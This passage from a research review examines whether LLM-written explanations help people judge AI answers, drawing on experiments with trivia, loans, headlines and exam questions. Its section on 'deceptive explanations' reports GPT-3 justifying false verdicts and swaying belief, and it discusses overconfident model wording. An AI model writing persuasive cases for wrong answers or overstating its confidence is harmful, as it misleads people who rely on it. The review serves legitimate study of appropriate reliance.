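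For the same reason, they object to judging people's reliance on AI by the outcome of each case. Suppose two loan applicants have identical records and the AI recommends the same decision for both, but only one repays. Judging by outcomes would count following the AI as right for one applicant and wrong for the other, although nobody could have told the two cases apart. They would rather judge whether people follow the AI when it is likely to do better than those people would on their own. By that standard, the people in the income experiment who followed more wrong predictions were not necessarily foolish, but the texts still failed to help them tell right predictions from wrong ones.

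The LSAT result seems to contradict the theory, because Cohen and colleagues took their expert explanations from an earlier LSAT experiment that Fok and Weld list among those whose explanations did not allow checking. Another of Fok and Weld's examples may explain the difference. Suppose a maze has three exits and the question is which is nearest. If the AI draws the shortest route to each exit, the reader can compare them, but if it draws only the route to the exit it recommends, the reader still has to find the other two. Fok and Weld expected only the drawing with all three routes to help, though they did not test this.

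ChatGPT-5's text resembled the second kind. A case for option B can sound convincing until the reader sees how option C bears on the argument. This would also explain the rise in recovery, since comments on all four options include comments on the correct one. The obvious test is to give one group the LLM's comments on its chosen option and another group its comments on all four, keeping everything else the same. Explanations that argue both for and against a single answer are a related idea.

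The RAVEN puzzles fit this account less well. They have definite rules and one correct answer, so an explanation should be easy to check. For example, a reader who is told that each row has one more circle than the last can count the circles. But the explanations did not improve accuracy. Cohen and colleagues suggest that people find it difficult to translate words into shapes and positions, whereas LSAT questions and their explanations are both in words. Fok and Weld could agree, since they treat checking as a matter of degree and say that presentation affects how easy an explanation is to check.

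That answer is reasonable, but it makes the theory hard to refute, because a defender can say that any explanation that helped was easy to check and any that didn't was too hard. Researchers need to measure ease of checking separately, before they look at decisions. They could time one group of people as they mark each step of an explanation right or wrong. If the theory is correct, the explanations that this group checked quickly and correctly should improve a second group's decisions most.

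Checking also requires knowledge of the subject, which dermatologists have. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, 76 dermatologists averaged 82.7 percent accuracy when they saw an AI's explanations with its predictions and 79.9 percent when they saw the predictions alone (p = 0.013). Thirty-four improved, 20 did worse and 22 stayed the same. The study supports the theory, but it does not describe the explanations as LLM-written, so it is not evidence about LLM writing.

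HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* reports that explanations made people without medical training better at judging whether moles were cancerous, largely because they tended to defer to the AI, and that LLM explanations were especially persuasive.

Fok and Weld argue that, for a single decision, it matters more that people can check an explanation than that it is faithful to the model's workings. A justification could therefore improve decisions even if the model reached its answer some other way, and the LSAT study suggests that some justifications do. A narrated attribution, by contrast, can accurately report which inputs affected a prediction, but this seldom shows whether the prediction is right. None of the LLM texts in these experiments was a narrated attribution, so the experiments don't show whether people decide better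 with SHAP scores turned into prose than with the prediction alone.

### The age of the models

Most of these texts came from models that are now old.

| Task | Model that wrote the explanations |
|---|---|
| Incomes and school results | GPT-4o, in March 2025 |
| Visual puzzles | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
| LSAT questions | ChatGPT-5 |
| Ratings between users | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Llama 4 Maverick |
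| Radiology cases | GPT-4, in a version from February 2024 |

ChatGPT-5, the newest of these models, had the best result compared with an answer alone. But it was also used on a different task and with a prompt that covered every option, so this doesn't show that newer models explain better. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that their studies can't separate the effects of task, model and type of explanation.

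The lack of benefit for incomes and grades is the result most likely to hold for stronger models, because the facts in the table limit how well anyone can predict these outcomes, and better writing can't add facts that the table lacks. Marusich and colleagues also gave their prompts to GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 and measured the tone and persuasiveness of the output automatically. The three styles differed in much the same way as with GPT-4o. The researchers don't expect people to respond very differently, but they have not tested this. Truss and colleagues tested texts from an older and a newer model on people and found similar rises in ratings, but they did not measure decisions.

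The puzzle result is more likely to change. In the first study, Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved only 10 of 16 puzzles and sometimes had such trouble counting the shapes that the researchers added the counts to its prompt. A model that processes the puzzle image accurately could describe the rule more clearly. It might also mark the pattern on the image itself, so readers don't have to translate words into shapes.

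Stronger models also make fewer mistakes, so an explanation can add less by helping people catch them. Suppose the AI were right on 95 percent of LSAT questions, and students accepted its right answers and corrected its wrong ones at the same rates as before. They would score 87 percent with the LLM explanation, 61 percent with the answer alone, and 95 percent if they accepted every answer. Only one point of the explanation's 26-point gain over the answer alone would come from correcting the AI's mistakes. The rest would come from accepting more right answers, which a short note about the AI's track record might achieve just as well.

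To study how people catch such a model's mistakes, researchers would need questions that it still gets wrong. People would probably also find those questions harder to answer, and the explanations harder to check.

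## Reliance on correct and incorrect answers

People who see an LLM explanation tend to accept more of an AI's answers than people who see the answers alone. In most experiments that count right and wrong answers separately, they accept more of both.

The average rate at which people accept an AI's answers doesn't show whether an explanation improves their accuracy. Suppose an AI answers yes/no questions and is right half the time, and people accept 70 percent of both its right and wrong answers. Their accuracy is 50 percent. A new explanation then raises average acceptance to 80 percent. If people now accept 90 percent of the right answers and still 70 percent of the wrong ones, their accuracy rises to 60 percent. If they instead accept 90 percent of the wrong answers and still 70 percent of the right ones, it falls to 40 percent.

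Accuracy alone is not enough either, because it can rise when people accept more right answers or when they get better at telling right answers from wrong ones (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026, *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*).

Stated trust also cannot replace a measure of reliance. *Show me the evidence* (2026) points out that people may accept a wrong answer because they trust the AI too much, but also by mistake or to avoid responsibility for the decision.

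### Twelve questions that most people get wrong

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Sunnie Kim and colleagues began by watching 16 people use ChatGPT to answer factual and mathematical questions. People ended up agreeing with ChatGPT's first answer in 33 of the 34 cases where it was right and 9 of the 13 where it was wrong.

They then ran a preregistered experiment with 308 American adults. Each person answered eight questions with two possible answers, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. For each question they saw a response from "Theta", an invented LLM. The researchers had prepared Theta's responses with ChatGPT and Perplexity, an AI search engine.

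Theta's answer was right or wrong, with or without an explanation, and with or without three links to sources. Each participant saw each of the eight combinations once, so Theta was right half the time. Participants did not know this and never learned whether an answer had been right. They could open the links but were not allowed to search the web themselves.

The explanations were justifications of at most 180 words. To get a justification for a wrong answer, the researchers asked ChatGPT why that answer was correct. For the answer-only baseline, they removed only the explanation.

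| What came with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Discrimination | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | −11.0 points | 44.5% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −4.6 points | 47.7% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | +5.2 points | 52.6% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | +3.0 points | 51.5% |

(The last two columns follow from the acceptance rates. Accuracy is the average of the share of right answers that people accepted and the share of wrong ones that they rejected.)

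When Theta gave no sources, explanations raised people's acceptance of its right answers by 11.0 percentage points and of its wrong answers by 4.6. People therefore caught fewer of its errors, 17.2 percent instead of 21.8. Discrimination, meaning acceptance of right answers minus acceptance of wrong ones, still improved slightly, from −11.0 to −4.6 points, because acceptance of right answers rose more. However, Kim and colleagues did not find a significant difference between the two rises, so the improvement in discrimination may be due to chance.

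Participants also rated how well each response justified its answer, on a scale from 1 to 7. Explanations roughly doubled these ratings, whether the answer was right (5.52) or wrong (5.51). Explanations also reduced the share of participants who wanted to ask Theta a follow-up question, from 71 to 28 percent when the answer was right and from 65 to 28 percent when it was wrong.

### When the gain outweighs the loss

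Whether these explanations help overall depends on how often the AI is right. If p is the share of its answers that are right, the change in people's accuracy, in percentage points, is

net gain = 11.0p − 4.6(1 − p) = 15.6p − 4.6

This is zero when p = 4.6 / 15.6, or about 29 percent. The explanations lower accuracy when p is below that value and raise it when p is above.

| AI is right | Accuracy, answer only | Accuracy with explanation | Net gain |
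|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of the time | 30.9% | 29.4% | −1.5 points |
| 50% of the time | 44.5% | 47.7% | +3.2 points |
| 90% of the time | 62.7% | 72.1% | +9.4 points |

If an AI answers 900 of 1,000 questions correctly, people who see explanations accept about 704 of the correct answers, compared with 605 without explanations. They catch only 17 of the 100 errors, compared with 22. Their accuracy still rises by more than nine percentage points because the AI makes so few errors.

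The calculation treats accepting a wrong answer and rejecting a right one as equally bad, which is often unrealistic. A doctor who accepts a wrong diagnosis may do far more damage than one who spends an extra hour checking a right one. In the example, users given explanations reject 99 fewer right answers and accept 4.6 more wrong ones. The explanations are therefore worth having unless accepting a wrong answer does more than about 22 times as much harm as rejecting a right one.

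The formula also assumes that the effects of 11.0 and 4.6 points stay the same whatever the AI's accuracy, which is doubtful. People who use an AI that is right nine times in ten will probably learn to accept its answers without explanations, so adding explanations would have less effect. A better model's remaining errors may also be subtler, and its arguments for them more convincing. Kim and colleagues tested only an AI with 50 percent accuracy and call for research on whether the effects change with accuracy.

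The choice of questions matters even more. The researchers wrote 32 questions based on two children's books of surprising facts and tested them on 50 people who had no AI help. They kept the 12 that fewer than half had answered correctly. Most people guessed wrong on these questions, so Theta's wrong answers tended to sound more plausible than its right ones. This is why people accepted 78 percent of the wrong answers even without an explanation. An explanation had little room to raise that figure, and more room to persuade people of surprising correct answers.

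On questions where people's hunches are usually right, explanations could instead increase acceptance of wrong answers more than right ones. If they added 11.0 points to the acceptance of wrong answers and only 4.6 to the acceptance of right ones, about 71 percent of answers would have to be right for explanations to break even, instead of 29 percent.

Each acceptance rate is based on 308 answers, so either effect could also easily be off by six or seven points through chance alone. The true loss on wrong answers could be zero or as large as the gain on right ones. If the loss and gain were equal, explanations would help only if the AI were right more than half the time.

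The study by Mishra and colleagues is a useful check because they did not choose cases that people usually get wrong. They asked 240 people in Germany and Austria, all with some experience of buying or evaluating used cars, whether the prices in 16 online listings were reasonable or too high. Three car experts had judged the listings beforehand. GPT-5.1's advice was right 75 percent of the time, and half the participants also saw its reasons.

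The reasons raised agreement with right advice from 69.9 to 74.6 percent (p = 0.007). They lowered the rate at which people overrode wrong advice from 40.0 to 37.7 percent, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.515). With 75 percent of the advice right, the same calculation gives a net gain of 4.7 × 0.75 − 2.3 × 0.25 = 2.95 points, close to the reported 2.9. The break-even point, where the net gain would be zero, is about 33 percent right advice, close to the figure for the trivia questions.

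The paper uses "appropriate reliance" to mean the share of correct decisions. Mishra and colleagues warn against taking the term to mean that people had become more discerning, because the effect of explanations did not differ measurably between right and wrong advice.

They also tested a display that showed separate verdicts based on the photographs and on the car's specifications. The loss was clearer with this display. Agreement with right advice rose by 4.9 points, but people overrode wrong advice in 35.8 percent of cases instead of 41.9 percent (p = 0.040). The change came mainly from cars on which the two verdicts agreed. People apparently took agreement as a sign that the advice was right, although the researchers had chosen the listings so that agreement did not make the advice more likely to be right.

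The LSAT study by Cohen and colleagues is an exception to this pattern because its LLM explanations helped people accept more right answers and correct more wrong ones.

### Sources and contradictions

In the trivia experiment, when answers came without an explanation, adding source links raised acceptance of correct answers from 67.2 to 73.4 percent and lowered acceptance of incorrect ones from 78.2 to 68.2 percent. The difference between these two effects is significant (p = 0.002).

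Whether to add an explanation to the sources again depends on the AI's accuracy. Adding one raised acceptance of right answers by 6.5 points and of wrong answers by 8.7. Sources alone therefore give the best results if the AI is right less than about 57 percent of the time, and sources with an explanation do better above that. An explanation without sources did worse than one with sources on both right and wrong answers, so it would give worse results at any level of accuracy.

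Of the 308 participants, 189 never clicked a source link, and participants opened at least one source in only 26 percent of the cases that had them. When Theta was wrong, those who clicked answered correctly 37.0 percent of the time, compared with 24.2 percent for those who didn't. The people who clicked may have been more careful, so the gap does not measure the effect of reading the sources. Participants clicked slightly less often when there was an explanation (25.0 against 28.2 percent when Theta was right), perhaps because a good explanation made checking seem unnecessary, but the evidence for a difference is weak (p = 0.086).

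These links were also unusually good, leading to real, relevant pages that were mostly accurate. LLMs sometimes cite pages that don't exist or don't support the claim, and a reader who trusts links without opening them won't notice. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (2025), people rated answers with citations as more trustworthy than answers without them, but five citations raised trust no more than one. They rated answers with random citations as less trustworthy than answers with valid ones, so at least some readers notice when a source is irrelevant.

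People also accepted wrong answers less often when the explanation contradicted itself. Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers did so. One stated that skin has a higher percentage of water than lungs, then gave the figures as 64 percent for skin and 83 percent for lungs. People accepted 69.7 percent of the wrong answers with contradictory explanations and 83.3 percent of those with consistent ones (p = 0.002).

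This shows that some people read closely enough to notice a problem. Still, about seven in ten accepted an answer that its own explanation contradicted, even though Kim and colleagues expected most people to be able to spot the contradictions.

The comparison is weaker than the others in the experiment because the researchers did not create the contradictions. ChatGPT happened to produce them on three questions, and people may have been more willing to doubt the wrong answers to those questions anyway. None of the right answers had a contradictory explanation, so the experiment could not test whether contradictions make people reject right answers just as often. If they do, highlighting them would make people doubt more answers without helping them tell right from wrong.

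### Loan decisions with a dashboard or a chatbot

Theta's explanations were arguments for an answer. In a loan-application experiment by He and colleagues, people instead received explanations of how a model had reached its prediction, delivered in different ways. The GPT-4 group did worst at naming the inputs that mattered most to the model. The experiment also measured trust and reliance.

Participants each judged ten applicants. They first decided alone, then saw the AI's prediction and could change their minds. The AI was wrong about three of the ten. One group saw only the prediction, while the others could also explore five kinds of explanation, including SHAP scores and the smallest change to an applicant's details that would reverse the prediction.

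The dashboard showed these explanations under tabs. The two scripted chatbots used buttons and prewritten messages, and one of them also commented on the inputs the user had considered most important. Users could type any question to the GPT-4 chatbot, which chose a suitable explanation and put it into words. The scripted chatbots are the closest to templates in this experiment.

| | Prediction only | Dashboard | Scripted chatbot | Scripted chatbot with comments | GPT-4 chatbot |
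|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 61 | 61 | 62 | 61 | 61 |
| Final accuracy | 62% | 65% | 67% | 64% | 63% |
| Final agreement with the AI | 74% | 86% | 89% | 85% | 89% |
| Switched to the AI's answer when it was right and they were wrong | 35% | 50% | 60% | 52% | 48% |
| Kept their own answer when they were right and the AI was wrong | 57% | 29% | 23% | 26% | 11% |

All four kinds of explanation made people agree with the AI more often, and none significantly improved accuracy. When the AI's advice was wrong, people who saw only its prediction kept their correct answer 57 percent of the time, compared with 11 percent for those with the GPT-4 chatbot (last row). This is a very large difference, about 1.2 standard deviations.

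The averages also make it possible to work out how often each group accepted right and wrong advice. Let c be the share of right predictions that people followed and w the share of wrong ones. With seven right predictions and three wrong ones,

agreement = 0.7c + 0.3w

accuracy = 0.7c + 0.3(1 − w)

Subtracting the second line from the first gives 0.6w − 0.3. In the group that saw only the prediction, agreement was 12 points higher than accuracy, so w = (0.12 + 0.3) / 0.6 = 0.70, and c is about 0.76.

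| | Followed right predictions | Followed wrong predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | 76% | 70% |
| Dashboard | 86% | 85% |
| Scripted chatbot | 90% | 87% |
| Scripted chatbot with comments | 85% | 85% |
| GPT-4 chatbot | 87% | 93% |

(These figures could be off by a point or two because the published averages are rounded.)

With the GPT-4 chatbot, acceptance rose by about 11 points for right predictions and 23 for wrong ones. The net-gain formula gives a break-even point at an AI accuracy of about 67 percent. The AI was right 70 percent of the time, so the accuracy of people's decisions barely changed. With a less accurate AI, the chatbot would probably have made their decisions worse. The break-even point in the trivia experiment was much lower, at 29 percent, which is a good reason not to apply that figure elsewhere.

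It is less clear that GPT-4 caused the difference, although He and colleagues write that the LLM "amplified" overreliance. The GPT-4 group kept correct answers significantly less often than the dashboard group (11 against 29 percent, about half a standard deviation), but not significantly less often than either group with a scripted chatbot. Each person saw only three wrong predictions, which makes this measure very imprecise. The researchers also added the GPT-4 group later, outside their preregistered plan.

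The chatbots differed in more than their wording. GPT-4 users could ask for an opinion, and some asked whether the chatbot thought the applicant was creditworthy. They spent an average of 62 minutes on the study, compared with 45 to 52 minutes for users of the scripted chatbots and 22 minutes for people who saw only the prediction. They also looked at charts of how one input affects predictions in general about 4 times per person, instead of 14. A fair test of the LLM's prose would give both groups the same explanations in the same order.

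People's trust ratings were a poor guide to how they relied on the AI. People with the dashboard or a scripted chatbot rated the AI as easier to understand and predict than people who saw only the prediction did. The groups did not differ significantly in how reliable they considered the AI or how much they trusted it overall. The GPT-4 group followed more wrong predictions than any other group, although its ratings tended to be lower than those of the other groups with explanations.

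Across individuals, ratings of the explanations correlated with reliance on the AI but hardly with accuracy. People who found the explanations more useful agreed with the AI more often (a correlation of 0.36) and were less likely to keep a correct answer when the AI was wrong (−0.30). The correlation between usefulness ratings and accuracy was only 0.13, which just missed significance (p = 0.051), and clarity ratings had no correlation with accuracy (0.002).

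### The illusion of explanatory depth

He and colleagues suspect that participants relied on the AI too much because of the illusion of explanatory depth, people's tendency to overestimate how well they understand something. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) recounts how the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil demonstrated the illusion with everyday objects such as bicycles and zippers. People felt sure they knew how these things worked, but their confidence fell sharply when they had to explain them in detail.

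*Irresponsible Counselors* also describes a study by Chromik and colleagues that found a similar effect with AI. After seeing explanations that seemed understandable, users felt they understood a model's behaviour but did badly at predicting its decisions in new cases.

The illusion can explain the loan results only if people feel that they understand more than they do and this feeling makes them accept wrong advice. The GPT-4 group's results offer some support for the first condition, because its members scored poorly on the important inputs but found the explanations about as clear as the other groups did.

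The second part has weaker support. People who felt they understood the important inputs better were less likely to keep a correct answer when the AI was wrong (−0.29), but so were people who scored better on the test of those inputs (−0.30). If false understanding were the problem, people who did understand the inputs should have been less affected.

The test may be flawed because it asked about people's own decisions. Someone who copied the AI's answer and reasons would score highly, so the test may partly measure deference.

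The experiment also left out the step that made Rozenblit and Keil's demonstration convincing, which was to have people attempt an explanation and then rate their understanding again. Participants rated their understanding only at the end. A direct test would have them rate it, describe how the model decides or predict its next few decisions, and then rate it again. If the illusion is the cause, ratings should fall after the attempt, and participants should then reject more of the AI's wrong predictions. If they keep accepting them, another cause is more likely, such as the effort they have put into the conversation or the impression that a fluent chatbot must be competent.

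### Explanations for false verdicts

With Theta and the loan model, people got wrong answers from a system meant to help them. Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025) treat the same problem as a form of misinformation in *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*. They call an explanation "deceptive" if it defends a wrong verdict, whether or not anyone intends to mislead.

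In their preregistered experiment, 589 people judged news headlines and another 610 judged trivia statements. (An earlier version of the paper, *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024), reports 1,192 people in total.) Each person rated 20 statements from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true), saw feedback from an AI and could then change the rating. Some people saw only a verdict of true or false, and others also saw a reason. Everyone got both right and wrong verdicts. GPT-3 wrote the reasons by completing the phrases "This is TRUE because" and "This is FALSE because".

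The regression results for the headlines imply these average ratings:

| Feedback from the AI | True headlines | False headlines | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right verdict | 3.62 | 1.68 | 1.94 |
| Right verdict and explanation | 3.77 | 1.61 | 2.16 |
| Wrong verdict | 2.61 | 2.39 | 0.22 |
| Wrong verdict and explanation | 2.36 | 2.64 | −0.28 |

When people saw only a wrong verdict, they still believed true headlines slightly more than false ones, but when the verdict came with an explanation, they believed the false ones more. The explanation moved belief by a quarter of a point in each case. The paper's figures for these effects, 0.32 and −0.72, are interaction terms, which describe how the effect of an explanation differs between conditions, not how far beliefs moved.

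An incorrect verdict without an explanation lowered belief in true headlines by about one point compared with a correct verdict. Adding an explanation to the incorrect verdict lowered belief by about another quarter of a point.

Explanations did more harm when the AI was wrong than good when it was right. They widened the gap in belief between true and false headlines by 0.22 points when the AI's verdict was right and narrowed it by 0.50 points when the verdict was wrong. If those effects stayed fixed, explanations would help people tell true headlines from false ones only if the AI was right more than about 69 percent of the time. This threshold is much closer to the GPT-4 chatbot's than to Theta's, although the comparison is loose because this one is based on points of belief.

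For the trivia statements, explanations made no significant difference. A wrong verdict without an explanation was enough to make people believe false statements (3.48) more than true ones (2.43). Perhaps most people had no opinion on the trivia and accepted the AI's verdict, whereas they had some idea of which headlines were plausible and needed more persuasion.

Danry and colleagues also report that deceptive explanations changed people's ratings more than honest ones did, by 0.40 points for true headlines and 0.29 for false ones. They did not preregister this test, and the difference may be weak evidence about the explanations themselves, because people who start out leaning toward the truth have more room to move away from it than toward it. Someone who rates a true headline 4, for example, can move up by only one point after an honest explanation but down by three after a deceptive one.

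Bad logic in an explanation affected how people rated false headlines but made no significant difference for true ones. The researchers checked whether each verdict would follow if its explanation were true. As an example of bad logic, their paper describes an imaginary AI that blames vaccine production for the climate crisis and cites two real manufacturing processes that don't support the conclusion. People's average rating of false headlines was about 2.35 when the explanation had a flaw of this kind, compared with 2.58 when the logic was sound. The lower rating is roughly the same as when people saw the wrong verdict without an explanation, so the flawed explanations seem to have added nothing.

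These explanations came from an old model, and the researchers filtered them for quality. A current model could write more convincing explanations without a filter, and might make fewer of the logical errors that cause readers to be wary.

People who rated themselves as more knowledgeable about a headline's topic were more inclined to believe false headlines that came with deceptive explanations (p = 0.02). Danry and colleagues suggest overconfidence as the reason. But participants rated their knowledge after seeing the AI's feedback, so reading a plausible explanation may have made them feel better informed.

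## Whether confidence and stated trust match correctness

People who read an LLM explanation tend to be more confident in the AI's answer than its accuracy justifies. The trust they report on a questionnaire only weakly predicts how often they follow the AI.

### Calibration and discrimination

A person's confidence is calibrated if it matches the share of right answers at every level, and *expected calibration error* measures how far she falls short of this. It sorts answers into groups by confidence, finds the gap in each group between average confidence and the share of right answers, and averages the gaps, with more weight for larger groups:

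calibration error = sum over groups of (answers in group ÷ all answers) × |confidence − share right|

Suppose she rates 100 of an AI's answers.

| Her confidence | Answers | Right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 60 | 42 (70%) | 20 points |
| 60% | 40 | 24 (60%) | 0 points |

Her calibration error is 0.6 × 20 + 0.4 × 0 = 12 points.

A user can have a low calibration error and still be unable to tell right answers from wrong ones. If an AI gets 60 of 100 answers right and she gives every answer 60 percent confidence, her calibration error is zero, but her ratings don't distinguish the 60 right answers from the 40 wrong ones. Another user might give every right answer 100 percent and every wrong one 80 percent. His ratings separate right from wrong perfectly, but his calibration error is 0.4 × 80 = 32 points, because all the answers he rated at 80 percent are wrong.

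A user can discriminate well between right and wrong answers and still be poorly calibrated. Researchers measure discrimination in confidence ratings with the AUC ("area under the curve"), the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher rating than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. When users only accept or reject answers, the AUC is 0.5 plus half the difference between their acceptance rates for right and wrong answers. Someone who accepts 70 percent of right answers and 30 percent of wrong ones has a discrimination of 40 percentage points and an AUC of 0.5 + 0.40/2 = 0.70.

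### How sure people are of an LLM's answers

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) measured both abilities in people who had read LLM explanations. In the first experiment, 122 Americans each saw 40 questions with an LLM's answer and its default explanation (the one it wrote when the prompt simply asked for an explanation), and estimated the probability that each answer was right. GPT-3.5 and PaLM2 answered multiple-choice questions from school and professional exams, and GPT-4o mini answered trivia questions.

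The researchers compared these estimates with the model's own confidence, which participants never saw. An LLM assigns probabilities to possible next words, so on a multiple-choice question its confidence is the probability it gives to the letter it picks. For the trivia questions, the researchers asked GPT-4o mini whether its answer was true or false and used the probability it gave to "true".

| | GPT-3.5 | PaLM2 | GPT-4o mini |
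|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration error, model | 10 points | 15 points | 14 points |
| Calibration error, people | 26 points | 29 points | 17 points |
| AUC, model | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| AUC, people | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.59 |

People were worse than the model on both measures with all three LLMs. Their AUC of 0.59 is equivalent to accepting right answers only 18 percentage points more often than wrong ones, while the model's 0.75 is equivalent to a 50-point difference. The model's probabilities therefore contained a good deal of information about which answers were wrong, but the explanations conveyed little of it. People who considered themselves knowledgeable about a topic did no better.

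Most of people's calibration error on the multiple-choice questions was overconfidence. Part of this overconfidence may come from how the researchers chose the questions, because they wanted a spread of model confidence and so included many on which the model was unsure. GPT-4o mini answered 85 percent of a sample of 5,000 trivia questions correctly, but only 63 percent of those in the experiment. Someone who expected it to be right 85 percent of the time would have looked overconfident, even though that estimate matched its accuracy on the larger sample. The choice of questions can't explain the result for PaLM2, which was about as accurate on the selected questions (50 percent) as on the full set (51 percent), and whose readers had the largest calibration error.

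Individuals may have been less well calibrated than the table shows. The researchers pooled everyone's ratings because 40 per person were too few to calculate individual calibration errors. When ratings are pooled, one person's overconfidence can cancel out another's underconfidence.

Steyvers and colleagues offer two possible reasons, neither of which they tested, why LLMs write more confidently than their own probabilities justify. One is that once a model has given an answer, it goes on to produce text that fits that answer. The other is training on human preferences, in which developers adjust the model to produce more of the kind of text people chose over alternatives. People tend to prefer long, detailed explanations, so this training may reward text that is more convincing than it should be. If so, people's liking for an explanation would be one cause of their misplaced confidence.

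### Longer explanations

In a second experiment, another 179 people saw explanations of three lengths. The long ones had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the short ones 24 to 34. The shortest were close to an answer-only baseline. They had about nine words and gave only the answer and a level of confidence, as in "I am sure that the answer is [A]".

Short explanations made people more confident than the nine-word statements did, and long explanations made them more confident still. But people were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones with long explanations than with the nine-word statements (AUC 0.54 versus 0.57). The Bayes factor for this difference was 0.23, which means the data fit "no difference" about four times better than "some difference".

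Both AUCs are lower than in the first experiment, probably because the researchers also varied how sure the text sounded, regardless of whether the answer was likely to be right. Wording unrelated to accuracy makes people's ratings less informative.

Other experiments fit this pattern. In the study by Cohen and colleagues, explanations made students solving visual puzzles more confident without changing their accuracy. In the study by Marusich and colleagues, texts about incomes and school results did not significantly change calibration. Average confidence and accuracy both rose in the volunteer study by Wang and colleagues, but that doesn't show that people were more confident in their correct answers than in their wrong ones.

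### Wording that matches the model's confidence

The second experiment also tested whether people respond to expressions of doubt. For each answer, the LLM wrote versions that began by saying it was "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure". People's confidence followed the wording closely with all three models.

The researchers then asked what would happen if the wording always matched the model's own confidence. They reanalyzed the existing ratings rather than running a new experiment, keeping only those in which the wording happened to match. For GPT-3.5, a match meant "not sure" when the model's probability was at most 65 percent, "sure" when it was above 75 percent, and "somewhat sure" in between.

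In the ratings that remained, calibration error fell from 26 to 15 points for GPT-3.5, from 29 to 23 for PaLM2, and from 17 to 11 for GPT-4o mini. AUC rose to between 0.65 and 0.69. A follow-up with 81 people, in which the LLM rewrote its default explanation to sound more or less sure, gave similar results for the two models it covered.

These gains are somewhat inflated because the researchers chose the cut-offs that gave the best results on the same data. Averaged over all possible cut-offs, the figures for GPT-3.5 were 20 points and 0.65, still better than with default explanations. In a live test, people might learn to use "not sure" more after seeing that it really did signal errors, or they might stop noticing a phrase that came up in every answer.

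The prompts also changed the reasoning as well as the tone. One physics question was about two carts that collide and stick together, and the right answer was that they have the same velocity. GPT-3.5, told to explain why it was unsure, wrote that the carts might be moving in different directions, which is impossible if they are stuck together. Some of the doubt therefore came with bad reasons, and a knowledgeable reader might have noticed those more than the doubt.

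Matched wording made people's confidence better calibrated but didn't make their own answers more accurate. After each multiple-choice question, people gave their own answer, which agreed with the LLM's 82 percent of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33 percent of the time, while the LLM was right on 39 percent of those questions. They could better tell which answers to doubt but knew too little to pick the right one from the other three. Outside an experiment, they could look up the answer or ask someone, so the warning might be more useful.

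In an announcement by UC Irvine (2025), his university, Steyvers says that developers can train LLMs to provide explanations that help people gauge uncertainty. That depends on how well the model's own confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. The three models in the study are old, but *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) reviews later work and finds AUCs mostly between 0.70 and 0.85 on factual questions, about the same as for these three. At that level, cutting a model's errors from 25 to 5 percent by withholding doubtful answers would mean withholding more than half of its right ones. Wording matched to the model's confidence would similarly attach "not sure" to many right answers.

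A service that can't read a model's internal probabilities has to ask the model how sure it is, which seems to work less well. In a preregistered test of 11 LLMs, *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that confidence exceeded accuracy on average. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) compared 15 models on 200 questions and found that the most accurate model was not the best calibrated and that newer models were not always better. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), the stated confidence of five of the six frontier models was either unrelated to correctness or negatively related to it. That result comes from a single unusual task, but it is a good reason to check a model's confidence against its accuracy on the task at hand before including that confidence in an explanation.

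### Whether stated trust predicts behaviour

Participants in the study by Steyvers and colleagues gave a probability for each answer. In most trust questionnaires, participants rate the system as a whole, usually once, at the end. A single rating can't show whether they trusted right answers more than wrong ones, but it might still predict how often they follow the AI.

Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2023), in *My, my, how can I resist you?*, reported that confidence and stated trust did not match correctness. Eighty people read the lyrics of ten songs from old Eurovision Song Contests, heard 20 seconds of each, and guessed whether each song had finished first or last. They then saw the predictions of an AI called ABBA-cadabra and could change their guesses. The AI was imaginary, and the researchers set its predictions to be right half the time and to contradict each person on about half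 the songs.

Half the participants also saw "bogus" explanations, which sounded plausible but had no connection to how the predictions arose. The researchers picked a line of each song at random, told ChatGPT that this line had influenced the prediction most, and asked it to explain why. One explanation included praise for the singer's "emotive delivery", although the AI's supposed inputs were only the artist, the country and the lyrics.

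| | No explanation | Bogus explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 40 | 40 |
| Switched to the AI's answer at least once | 10 | 7 |
| Average share of disagreements in which they switched | 8% | 8% |
| Answered the trust questionnaire | 16 | 15 |
| Median trust (−2 to +2) | −0.55 | −0.22 |

Spillner and colleagues conclude that people given bogus explanations were slightly less likely to follow the AI but said they trusted it more. The figures barely support this, because none of the differences is statistically significant, the average switching rate was the same in both groups, and only 31 people answered the trust questions. The group with explanations also had less reason to switch, since it had done better before seeing the AI's predictions (70 percent correct against 63 percent) and three of its members knew several of the songs.

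Within that group, people who reported more trust also tended to switch more often, as one would expect if trust affects behaviour. In the other group, only one of the people who answered the questionnaire switched at all, so a link would have been hard to detect.

In their comments, most of the 23 people who gave their opinion of the explanations found them at least somewhat plausible, and nobody pointed out that some explanations mentioned things the AI could not have known. Yet most people kept their own answers, so they could evidently find an explanation convincing without acting on it.

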